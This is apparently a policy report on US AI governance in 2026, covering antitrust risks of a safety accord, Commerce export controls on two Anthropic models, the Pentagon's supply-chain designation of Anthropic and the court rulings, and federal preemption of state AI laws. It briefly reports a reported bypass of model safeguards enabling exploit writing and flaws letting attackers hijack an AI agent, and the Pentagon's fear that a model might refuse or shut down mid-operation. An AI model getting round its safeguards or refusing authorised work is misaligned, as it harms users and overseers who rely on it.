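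The case looks weak on the facts so far. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have had to allege facts that point to an actual agreement, and rivals who publicly praise the same essay have not necessarily agreed to do anything. But if the subscribers could prove an agreement, the companies could not defend it on safety grounds. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether they were right, because Congress had already decided in favor of competition.

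All four defendants signed the Accord eleven days after the suit. It includes a promise to "meet regularly to establish standards", which Crowell & Moring thinks may raise antitrust concerns. Companies often set technical standards together, and courts usually allow it if the process is fair. It becomes risky when a few of them use the standard against a competitor. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel tubing for electrical wires packed a standards association's meeting with new members to vote down plastic tubing, and the Supreme Court let the plastic manufacturer's lawsuit go ahead. An AI safety standard that made open models or small developers unacceptable to buyers could lead to a similar suit.

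Trump's signature doesn't protect the companies from antitrust suits. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that only Congress could grant immunity, rejecting oil companies' defense that federal officials had known of and approved their scheme to prop up gasoline prices. The Justice Department can state in a letter that it doesn't plan to sue over a proposed arrangement, but customers can still sue.

The Defense Production Act already offers one possible antitrust exemption. The president can sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defense, and companies that follow one have a defense against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. The attorney general has to approve the agreement, officials have to attend the meetings and keep transcripts, and the government has to give public notice of meetings to develop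 it. An accord made this way would take longer than the one the six companies signed and leave a much better public record.

The companies can also lobby together for a law or a rule with very little antitrust risk, because the Supreme Court held in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr* (1961) that the Sherman Act does not cover joint efforts to influence the government. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google therefore take less legal risk by jointly asking the government for a mandatory safety standard than by adopting the same standard among themselves.

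## Decisions about a single company or model

A mandatory standard would apply to every developer, but several of the government's most important decisions on AI in 2026 each applied to only one, and none of them rested on a rule about AI. In February and March, the Pentagon shut Anthropic out of military work. In June, the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models, and two weeks later the administration got OpenAI to limit the release of its newest model.

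### What one company can expect from the law

Two Supreme Court cases about property in Denver explain why the law treats a decision about one company differently from a rule. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city had charged the landowners along a street for paving it, and the Court held that they had a right to a hearing. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), Colorado officials had raised the taxable value of all property in Denver by 40 percent, and the Court held that individual owners had no such right. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that when a rule covers so many people, they can't each have a direct say in it, and that they are protected instead by their political power over the people who make the rules.

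In principle, a company that officials single out should get more of a hearing than one that falls under a general rule. It often does, for instance when the government bars a contractor for fraud. But officials have more freedom when they are choosing suppliers or citing national security, and they need no legal power to ask a company for a favor.

| Decision | Chance to respond first | Who gets the reasons | Court review |
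|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | Public comment | Everyone | Full review of reasons and authority |
| Debarment from federal contracts | Yes, normally 30 days | The company | Full review |
| Supply-chain exclusion under the Pentagon's own statute | None required by the statute | The Pentagon's files and Congress | Usually, in a district court |
| Supply-chain exclusion under the government-wide statute | 30 days, unless the matter is urgent | The company | In the federal appeals court in Washington |
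| Export letter to one company | None | The company | Very little |
| Contract term | Negotiation | Nobody | Mainly if one side breaks the contract |
| Testing agreement or informal request | Negotiation | Nobody | Practically none |

### CAISI's testing agreements

CAISI's agreements are the most cooperative of these arrangements. The Commerce Department announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, on 29 August 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. They gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release, and provided for joint research on testing. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in the spring of 2026, and neither announcement named Meta.

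Commerce announced these agreements without publishing their full text, so outsiders don't know how long before release the testers get a model or what happens if they find something alarming. The agreements don't give CAISI power to stop a release.

The public sees some of the results. In late 2024, the American and British institutes published joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, in both cases after the model was on sale. In September 2025, OpenAI said CAISI had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take over the agent's computer in about half of attempts, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. That month, CAISI also published a much harsher evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it could download without anyone's agreement. For American companies, publication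 seems to depend partly on the company's cooperation. This is a reasonable concession for early access, but it makes the published reports a poor sample of what CAISI finds.

Anthropic had been sharing models with the government for almost two years when Commerce restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its agreement to share them evidently did not protect it from other parts of the department.

### The export controls of June 2026

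On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei an "is informed" letter. These letters tell a company that it needs an export license for something it could previously send abroad without one. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce uses them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Commerce does not publish the letters, though a public restriction often follows.

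The letter to Anthropic was much broader. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a license before any foreign person anywhere could use either model. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not block only foreign users at such short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone.

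Lutnick's stated concern was that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to a Reuters report relayed by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*. Researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards that would let a user find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Amazon's chief executive had alerted the Treasury Secretary. Amazon competes with Anthropic but is also one of its largest investors, so a wish to hurt a rival is not an obvious explanation for the warning.

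Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them. If so, Commerce had a poor reason to restrict only Anthropic. Outsiders couldn't judge who was right because Commerce published neither the letter nor its evidence.

Lutnick relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the export regulations allow controls on items that might reach foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown thought the danger had some factual basis but that Commerce was using both powers in new ways. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had advised that using software remotely was not an export. The military intelligence rule names particular countries,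 but the letter covered every foreigner.

A rule making the same change would normally have gone through OIRA. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Instrument |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce requires licenses for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | "Is informed" letter |
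| 26 June | Commerce exempts approved partners and Anthropic's foreign employees, for Mythos 5 only | Second letter |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 approved partners | Government request |
| 30 June | Commerce ends the license requirement for both models | Third letter |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 | None known |

The restrictions on Anthropic lasted 18 days. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the third letter, in which Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a license for either model. In a notice that Willison (2026) reproduced, Anthropic promised to start restoring access the next day.

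One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, had sued to overturn the letter, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority, which is one of the few arguments the law allows against export controls. But 18 days is too short for most lawsuits to make much progress, and the end of the controls removed most of the reason for this one.

OpenAI showed the government what GPT-5.6 could do and shared its partners' names. It said it was limiting access at the government's request, as a "short-term step" while officials worked on a repeatable process. No known legal instrument required OpenAI to do any of this, and a court could do little about a request that a company accepted. But refusing would have been risky, because two weeks earlier a letter from Commerce had taken a competitor's best models off the market.

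Some observers suspected officials were singling out Anthropic because of its earlier fight with the Pentagon. OpenAI's treatment is some evidence against this, since it suggests officials were worried about powerful hacking tools in general. Timing may also explain why Anthropic got an order and OpenAI a request, since Anthropic's models were already in customers' hands while OpenAI could still hold its model back.

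Neither action depended on the June executive order, which disclaimed licensing power. Mayer Brown pointed out that Commerce could have taken a more general approach by publishing the technical features that concerned it and putting models with those features in a temporary category of the export control list. Developers would then have known in advance whether a new model was likely to concern the department.

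### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is much better documented because Anthropic sued. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the evidence in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided one of the company's two cases.

The military had used Claude since 2024 under terms that always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract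 for AI services. The order covered the whole industry, much as a rule would, but was issued without public comment.

On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise the Pentagon would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and banned military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon at about the same time.

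Hegseth formally signed the designation afterward, on 3 March, under two statutes, one specific to the Pentagon and one that applies across the government. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it received notice on 4 March but did not see the written determination under the government-wide statute until 19 March.

The government argued that a military cannot depend on a supplier that reserves a say over lawful operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, wrote that Anthropic wanted an "operational veto." He said that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude during a military operation. AI models are opaque, and Michael feared that if Anthropic thought the military had crossed one of the company's lines,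 it might disable Claude or change the model's behavior during fighting. The Pentagon would then be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party."

Commanders need to know what a system will do, and a developer that trains a model to refuse certain tasks could produce refusals that nobody predicted. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. But the uncertainty is a clearer reason to buy another company's model than to brand Anthropic a threat, and Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon switch.

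### Two courts and two answers

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it notice and a chance to respond. She also found that the statute the Pentagon relied on did not fit the facts, because Congress wrote it for adversaries that might secretly sabotage military systems, not for suppliers that openly insist on contract terms.

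The government offered little evidence for the designation. Michael's four-page memo, written three days after Hegseth's announcement, was the only analysis behind it. Neither side disputed in court that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it, or that the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each version first. The government instead raised the concern that Anthropic might hide something in a future model. The statute also required Hegseth to consider milder measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but his six letters to congressional committees contained no such discussion.

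Lin thought the government's conduct contradicted its fears, since Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic's services days before calling the company a risk. A military can depend on a supplier it distrusts, so the threat is less damning than it looks. Michael's email to Amodei on 4 March, the day after the designation, is harder to explain, because he wrote "we are very close here" about a new contract.

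Anthropic won because the agencies had carried out a retaliatory order. Lin rejected the separate claim that Trump lacked the power to order agencies to stop using the company's products, and she did not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic.

The challenge under the government-wide statute went straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, which hears such petitions if a company files within 60 days of notice (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges interfering in military purchasing during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

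On 25 September, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an operation to fail (Military Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). He thought the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from doing work the contract allowed (Associated Press, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

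The different statutes behind the two designations only partly explain why the courts reached different results. Government lawyers stressed that the designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). But the appeals court also rejected the retaliation claim, so the judges disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted. Lin looked mainly at what officials said and did around the decision, while the majority deferred to the Pentagon's judgment of the danger.

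The Washington appeals court's ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in military contracts. Lin's ruling blocks Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that contractors cut all ties with Anthropic. Axios expected the government to appeal Lin's ruling (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, and that request was still pending in mid-November.

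### Lobbying under the threat of retaliation

These cases changed what companies wanted from the government. In late June, Politico reported that executives at frontier companies thought the administration's improvised controls were worse than anything Biden had proposed. Their industry had donated heavily to Trump on the understanding that he would leave AI alone. One executive called the controls "a de facto European-style licensing regime", according to The Next Web.

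Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association, a trade group that represents leading AI companies, told Politico there was a "real need for a formal process". He said the industry was preparing a coordinated push for a framework through an executive order or legislation. Anthropic wanted a stricter version. After Commerce's letter, it repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Many other companies calling for formal rules probably wanted a predictable process with mild requirements.

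Companies were also afraid to press the White House for clarity. Industry representatives told Politico that doing so might bring export controls or other retaliation. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) quotes an adviser who works with major AI laboratories as saying, "It feels like they're walking on eggshells a little bit." The fear was reasonable, although most of these sources were anonymous and companies have an interest in presenting themselves as victims of arbitrary government. Michael had written in his memo that Anthropic's risk level rose partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press", so any company could see that arguing in public might be held against it. Anthropic estimated that the full restrictions would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

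A company that is afraid to speak publicly can still call an official, which probably moves more of the argument into private. A developer facing a letter from Commerce mostly needs its own models back, whereas in a rulemaking it asks for a definition or threshold that will also apply to its competitors. Anthropic got partial relief after two weeks and full relief four days later, much faster than a court would have acted.

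Trade associations offer companies some protection. Lekas's group and three others filed a joint brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, and associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief, in their personal capacities. Dean Ball, who wrote the White House's AI Action Plan, joined another brief. Ball, who was about to start a job at OpenAI, told Politico that the administration's concerns about the new models were legitimate but that it was probably overreacting.

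Anthropic sued the government twice and kept lobbying. Its lawsuits revealed contacts that were missing from the lobbying filings. The company's first-quarter lobbying report did not name the Pentagon, but the court file contains three months of emails between Amodei and Michael, including draft contract language. The government put the whole file on the court's public docket, so outsiders have a fuller account of these negotiations than of any other private dealings between a frontier developer and the Trump administration.

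## Lobbying Congress, and the campaign to override state AI laws

Commerce ended its restrictions on Anthropic's models with a letter, but no federal official can exempt a developer from a state law by letter. States enacted 145 AI laws in 2025, over 50 percent more than in 2024, according to S&P Global. Most frontier developers want federal law to override, or preempt, at least some of these laws. Since 2025, they and their allies have sought preemption from Congress, the president and federal agencies.

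### What a company needs from Congress

A company that wants a different executive order has to persuade only the president. A statute requires a majority of the House, usually 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and the president's signature. Committee chairs and party leaders can also stop a bill by never scheduling a vote. This makes it much easier to block a bill than to pass one.

Outsiders can see more of the process in Congress than at the White House. Congress publishes bills and their sponsors' names, and records members' votes on most important questions. The Lobbying Disclosure Act covers nearly all congressional staff, whereas in executive departments it covers mainly political appointees. But members often negotiate wording in private, leaders can add a provision to a long bill shortly before a vote, and the Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to Congress.

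A victory in Congress also lasts longer than an executive order, because a new president who dislikes a statute needs Congress to repeal it.

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. Congress can override state laws expressly, and courts sometimes find that a federal law overrides a state law by implication, for example because nobody could obey both. A federal law can set a ceiling, which stops states from requiring more, or a floor, which allows them to require more. An agency can override state law only by using a power that Congress gave it, as the Supreme Court held in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986).

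### The moratorium and the defense bill

In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, with no federal standard to replace them. The bill's text was public but more than a thousand pages long. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for it, said afterward that she hadn't known about the provision and would have voted no if she had.

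Republicans chose a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority. Every provision in such a bill has to affect federal spending or revenue more than incidentally, so senators tied the moratorium to federal broadband grants. They later changed the wording again, apparently at the request of the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on these rules, according to LawAI's *The AI moratorium*. That commentary is about how the new text would affect grants that states already had.

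The developers disagreed about the moratorium. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging senators to pass it. That March, OpenAI had made a narrower request for relief from state laws for companies that joined a voluntary federal program. Amodei argued in the New York Times that a ten-year moratorium was too blunt, and asked for a federal transparency requirement instead.

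Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with exceptions, then changed her mind and moved to strike the whole provision. The Senate agreed 99 to 1 on 1 July. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it once he had clearly lost, so the tally exaggerates how united the opposition was. Still, the moratorium failed in a Republican Congress that badly wanted to pass the rest of the bill.

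By November, Republicans were again circulating language to preempt state AI laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Their best chance of passing it was to attach it to the annual defense bill, which members are reluctant to vote down. Congress left the language out after substantial resistance from both parties, according to the law firm Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026).

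### The order of December 2025 and the March framework

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on 11 December 2025, days after the final defense bill appeared without a provision overriding state AI laws. Because a president cannot cancel state laws by order, Trump told agencies to use their existing powers against them and asked his advisers to write a proposal for Congress.

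Smith (2025) wrote in *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?* that Trump and Sacks had quietly scaled the order back. But they kept its main financial threat. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Issues Order Pledging to Withhold BEAD Funds From States* compared the signed order with an earlier draft and found the section on broadband money substantially the same. The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program is a $42.45 billion fund that Congress created in 2021 to extend internet access.

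| Agency | Task under the order | Progress | Public comment period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | Joined a case in Colorado in April 2026 and filed a statement in one in Minnesota in August | None |
| Commerce | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws by 11 March 2026 | Not published by late April | None announced |
| Commerce | Say by 11 March which states lose leftover broadband money | No guidance by 30 September | Took public input on uses of the money |
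| FTC | Explain by 11 March when federal law overrides state laws on AI output | Proposed a statement on 1 July | Until 31 July |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a national reporting standard for AI | Not due until 90 days after Commerce's list | None yet due |

On 20 March 2026, the White House released a four-page framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would displace many state AI laws. Jones Walker notes that it would have let states keep enforcing general laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. Axios described it as more a list of priorities than a plan, and doubted that Republicans could fit everything the White House wanted into one bipartisan bill. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

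Administration officials also pressured individual states. Axios reported that the White House was contacting legislators in Republican-led states about AI bills it disliked. One target was a Utah bill by Republican Representative Doug Fiefia that would have required AI companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Fiefia withdrew it in 2026 but told a panel in December that he would bring it back, according to Keith. No public record of such calls is required, and a legislator who receives one may struggle to tell whether the objection started with the White House or with a company.

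### What the agencies did

The Justice Department has done the most to challenge state AI laws, both times after a company had gone to court. xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026 over a law that required developers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026), xAI argued that the law would force it to change what its chatbot, Grok, says, in violation of the First Amendment, and that Colorado was regulating conduct in other states.

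Two weeks later, the Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case, and the court agreed. The department argued that Colorado's law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintentional differences between groups while exempting efforts to increase diversity. Without a federal AI statute, government lawyers had little basis for arguing preemption, so they relied on the Constitution instead, as any private plaintiff could.

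Colorado replaced the law in May, which gave xAI much of what it wanted without a court ruling. The lawsuits probably added to the pressure, but Colorado's legislature had already postponed the law once, and its governor, Jared Polis, had been asking for changes since he signed it in 2024.

xAI's second case concerns a Minnesota law that bans AI tools for "nudifying" images of people, with penalties of up to $500,000. A platform can be liable even if it didn't know what a user was doing, according to xAI, which says its own policies already forbid such images. The Justice Department filed a statement on 18 August. As Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, the department took no position on whether the judge should block the law, but argued that it went further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the industry. The filing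 sits awkwardly with the administration's promise to leave states free to protect children, although the Minnesota law also covers images of adults.

Commerce has been much slower. By late April, six weeks after the deadline, it had published neither its list of state laws nor the conditions for broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026) reported in September that about $21 billion would remain after Commerce had approved every state's plan, and that the department still had to say which states would lose access because of their AI laws. Keith (2026) reported in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* that three Democratic senators, two Republicans and an independent wrote to Lutnick at the end of that month to ask for the overdue guidance. New Hampshire alone was waiting for permission to use nearly $200 million.

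The legal basis for the threat looks weak. Lawfare explains that the order relies on the broadband law's provisions on approving states' plans and using the money, but that law doesn't mention AI. In *Pennhurst State School v. Halderman* (1981), the Supreme Court held that Congress must state the conditions on grants to states clearly, so that a state knows what it is agreeing to. The Senate had also just voted down a proposal to tie broadband money to state AI laws. That vote doesn't forbid the condition, but a state's lawyers would certainly cite it. Without the guidance, though, states have nothing definite to challenge, and a legislature that wants its share of the money has a reason to be careful about AI laws.

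The FCC's assignment depended on Commerce's list. To adopt a binding standard that overrode state laws, the FCC would ordinarily have to propose a rule and take comments. If it adopted one, a court would ask whether a law about communications covers AI developers.

Of the four agencies, only the FTC has held a formal comment period for its part of the order. It voted 2 to 0 to propose a statement that a company may be deceiving customers if it secretly distorts its model's answers for ideological reasons. The FTC (2026) cited Colorado's law as an example and argued that federal regulation implicitly overrides a state law of this kind wherever the two conflict. But Colorado had already repealed the anti-discrimination provision, as Westword's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* points out.

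The statement appeared in the Federal Register on 7 July, which left 24 days for comments. Because the statement is only guidance, the FTC doesn't have to respond to the comments. The digital rights group EFF (2026) asked the agency to withdraw it. EFF argued that the statement would make the FTC a judge of which AI answers are accurate, and that its vague wording would help officials improperly pressure developers. EPIC also told the FTC that the agency had no power to preempt state law. Moriarty (2026), writing in Tech Policy Press, thought the agency had barely tried to make a case for preemption.

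Taking comments might help the FTC a little in court. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave no weight to the Food and Drug Administration's view that its labeling rules overrode state law, partly because the agency had announced that view without giving states a chance to comment. But the FTC would have to show a real conflict between the ban on deception and a particular state law, and its statement was still a proposal at the end of November.

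Developers may not want everything in it either. Tyler Thompson, a lawyer quoted by Westword, said companies could face deception claims over how they tune their models. An AI company that welcomed the FTC's help against Colorado would also be accepting FTC review of its chatbot's political slant.

### OpenAI tries building on state law

By mid-2026, OpenAI was following a different plan. On 3 June, the day after Trump signed his order on advanced models, Altman went to Capitol Hill to promote the company's blueprint for federal oversight. According to Semafor, he met House Speaker Mike Johnson, the Democratic leaders Hakeem Jeffries and Chuck Schumer, other Democrats working on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders. He was also due to see Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. Altman had to meet all of them because none could pass a bill alone. The meetings were also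 more visible to reporters, who saw him on his way into Jeffries' office, than a phone call to the president usually is.

OpenAI asked Congress for a federal law that built on state laws rather than overriding them, an approach it called "reverse federalism". Those state laws included a fairly strong Illinois measure, which Anthropic also supported and which became law in July. Someone familiar with the industry's thinking told Semafor that states were getting ahead of federal preemption and that Trump's order hadn't achieved what many companies hoped. If several states pass similar laws that OpenAI finds acceptable, Congress has an obvious model to copy, and OpenAI has rules it can accept even if Congress does nothing.

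People with knowledge of the matter told Semafor in May that the White House had agreed to let OpenAI seek state regulation, although Trump's December order threatened states that passed AI laws he disliked. If they are right, a private understanding with one company changed how the administration applied a public order, and other developers had no way to know whether they would be treated the same way.

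Anthropic's position has changed less. It has said it would prefer a single federal standard, but it opposes removing state laws before a strong one exists, and it endorsed California's law on frontier models in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore moved closer on Illinois but still disagree elsewhere, such as on the Massachusetts proposal for frequent risk assessments. Google has publicly asked for federal law to override state AI laws. xAI has focused on lawsuits.

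Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill in the same week as Altman's visit. The draft would have overridden state laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*), but only those about AI development (GovTech, 2026, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*). They then introduced it as the FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast reports that the act would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports. States could still apply general laws, regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors and set terms for their own purchases.

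This was much less than the 2025 moratorium, and it came with federal duties for the companies. The change suggests that supporters of preemption must make concessions like these once they need Democratic votes.

### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and investors also tried to influence who is elected to Congress. Their largest super PAC, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with backing from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman, and the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway. It said it had raised $125 million in 2025, many times what OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on lobbying that year. It supports candidates of both parties who favor a single national framework. The first candidate it said it would oppose was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for the House who sponsored the RAISE Act, his state's law on frontier models.

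Anthropic backed the other side, announcing a $20 million gift in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group run by two former congressmen, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart. The group supports candidates who want AI safeguards and opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes stronger protections. It is a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors, but Anthropic chose to disclose its gift. Meta concentrated on state elections. The New York Times reported in February that the company planned to spend $65 million on them through its own committees.

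These figures predate most of the campaign, so the final totals are probably higher. Leading the Future reports to the Federal Election Commission, which publishes its donors and spending, while Meta's state committees report to the states.

The money didn't produce a Congress eager for preemption. In an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56 percent of voters said AI and data centers were a major or crucial influence on their vote for Congress. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws as a state legislator, also won a House seat. Because the committees supported candidates in both parties, the Democratic majority is a poor measure of their success. Individual members may still remember who paid for advertisements against Bores.

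### The bills after the elections

Trahan is now rewriting the FRONTIER Act. She proposes "floor preemption", under which state laws that protect people more than the federal law would stay in force. Obernolte has not signed on, and Politico reported that she may go ahead without him, according to Lau and colleagues. The new version would also add disclosure and audit duties for companies that use AI to build better AI.

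A floor would give developers much less than they wanted, because states could still set stricter rules. The bill's authors will also have to settle who decides whether a state law is "more protective". A law that requires a different kind of audit, for example, may be neither stricter nor weaker than the federal standard.

Witnesses for both sides spoke at a panel on 1 December, which Keith covered. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, said that companies needed harmonized rules, and gave the example of state laws that require age checks but restrict the personal data needed for those checks. Fiefia objected even to a temporary override, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI." EPIC's Alan Butler suggested that Congress match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve any direct conflicts. That would give companies something close to a national standard.

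The outgoing Congress still has a few weeks to act. Jones Walker warns that preemption could reappear in a must-pass bill, and government funding runs out on 11 December. After January, Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 they need to end debate and far too few to override a veto. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) expects preemption to become far less likely, state laws to keep setting the standard that companies follow, and Congress to start with hearings. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier developers to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them.

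### What the president could deliver alone

The Supreme Court has already rejected a president's attempt to override state law by memorandum. In 2005, George W. Bush told state courts to reconsider the cases of certain Mexican prisoners because an international court had ruled that the United States had violated their treaty rights. Texas refused, and in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Court sided with the state because Congress had not made the international ruling binding in American courts.

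Trump's order avoided that mistake by giving instructions only to federal agencies. He could supply government lawyers to support xAI, leave states uncertain about broadband money and discourage legislators like Fiefia, all of which has some value to a developer. But a developer still has to obey California's law, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. S&P Global reports that two House Republicans, Evans and Langworthy, had urged action against the New York law, calling the state a "de facto national regulator". Thompson expects states to move away from broad laws like Colorado's and toward narrower subjects with support from both parties, such as deepfakes and children's safety.

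The president can protect developers better from Congress than from the states. Until January 2029 he can veto any AI bill he thinks too strict, and Democrats can't override him without Republican help. Congress can respond through the budget, for instance by refusing to fund lawsuits against state AI laws, an option Jones Walker lists. Trump would then have to decide whether those lawsuits were worth a fight over government funding.

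## Is direct access worse than rulemaking?

Trump can veto any AI bill until January 2029, so companies that oppose regulation have good reason to keep talking to him. Critics often call the result regulatory capture, but people use the term loosely, and both sides of the AI policy dispute have accused each other of it.

### What counts as capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as a process in which an industry, by its own "intent and action", repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's own interest. They think that to prove capture, a critic must first describe the public interest clearly enough for others to dispute the description. The critic must then show that policy moved away from it and toward what the industry wanted, and that the industry's deliberate efforts plausibly caused much of the shift.

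A company's motive or gain is not enough to prove regulatory capture. Carpenter and Moss compare this to a murder case in which the victim had quarreled with his son days before, which makes the son a reasonable suspect but would not convict him. They criticize scholars for relying on an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the end of the Interstate Commerce Commission, because it would come to share the railroads' outlook. The letter records Olney's prediction but doesn't show how the commission behaved.

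The standard for proving capture is hard to meet. Carpenter and Moss's best American example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once decided whether an airline could enter the market, and they consider even that proof incomplete. According to New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, they concede that probably no case meets the standard without controversy. A failure to prove capture is therefore weak evidence that companies did not have too much influence.

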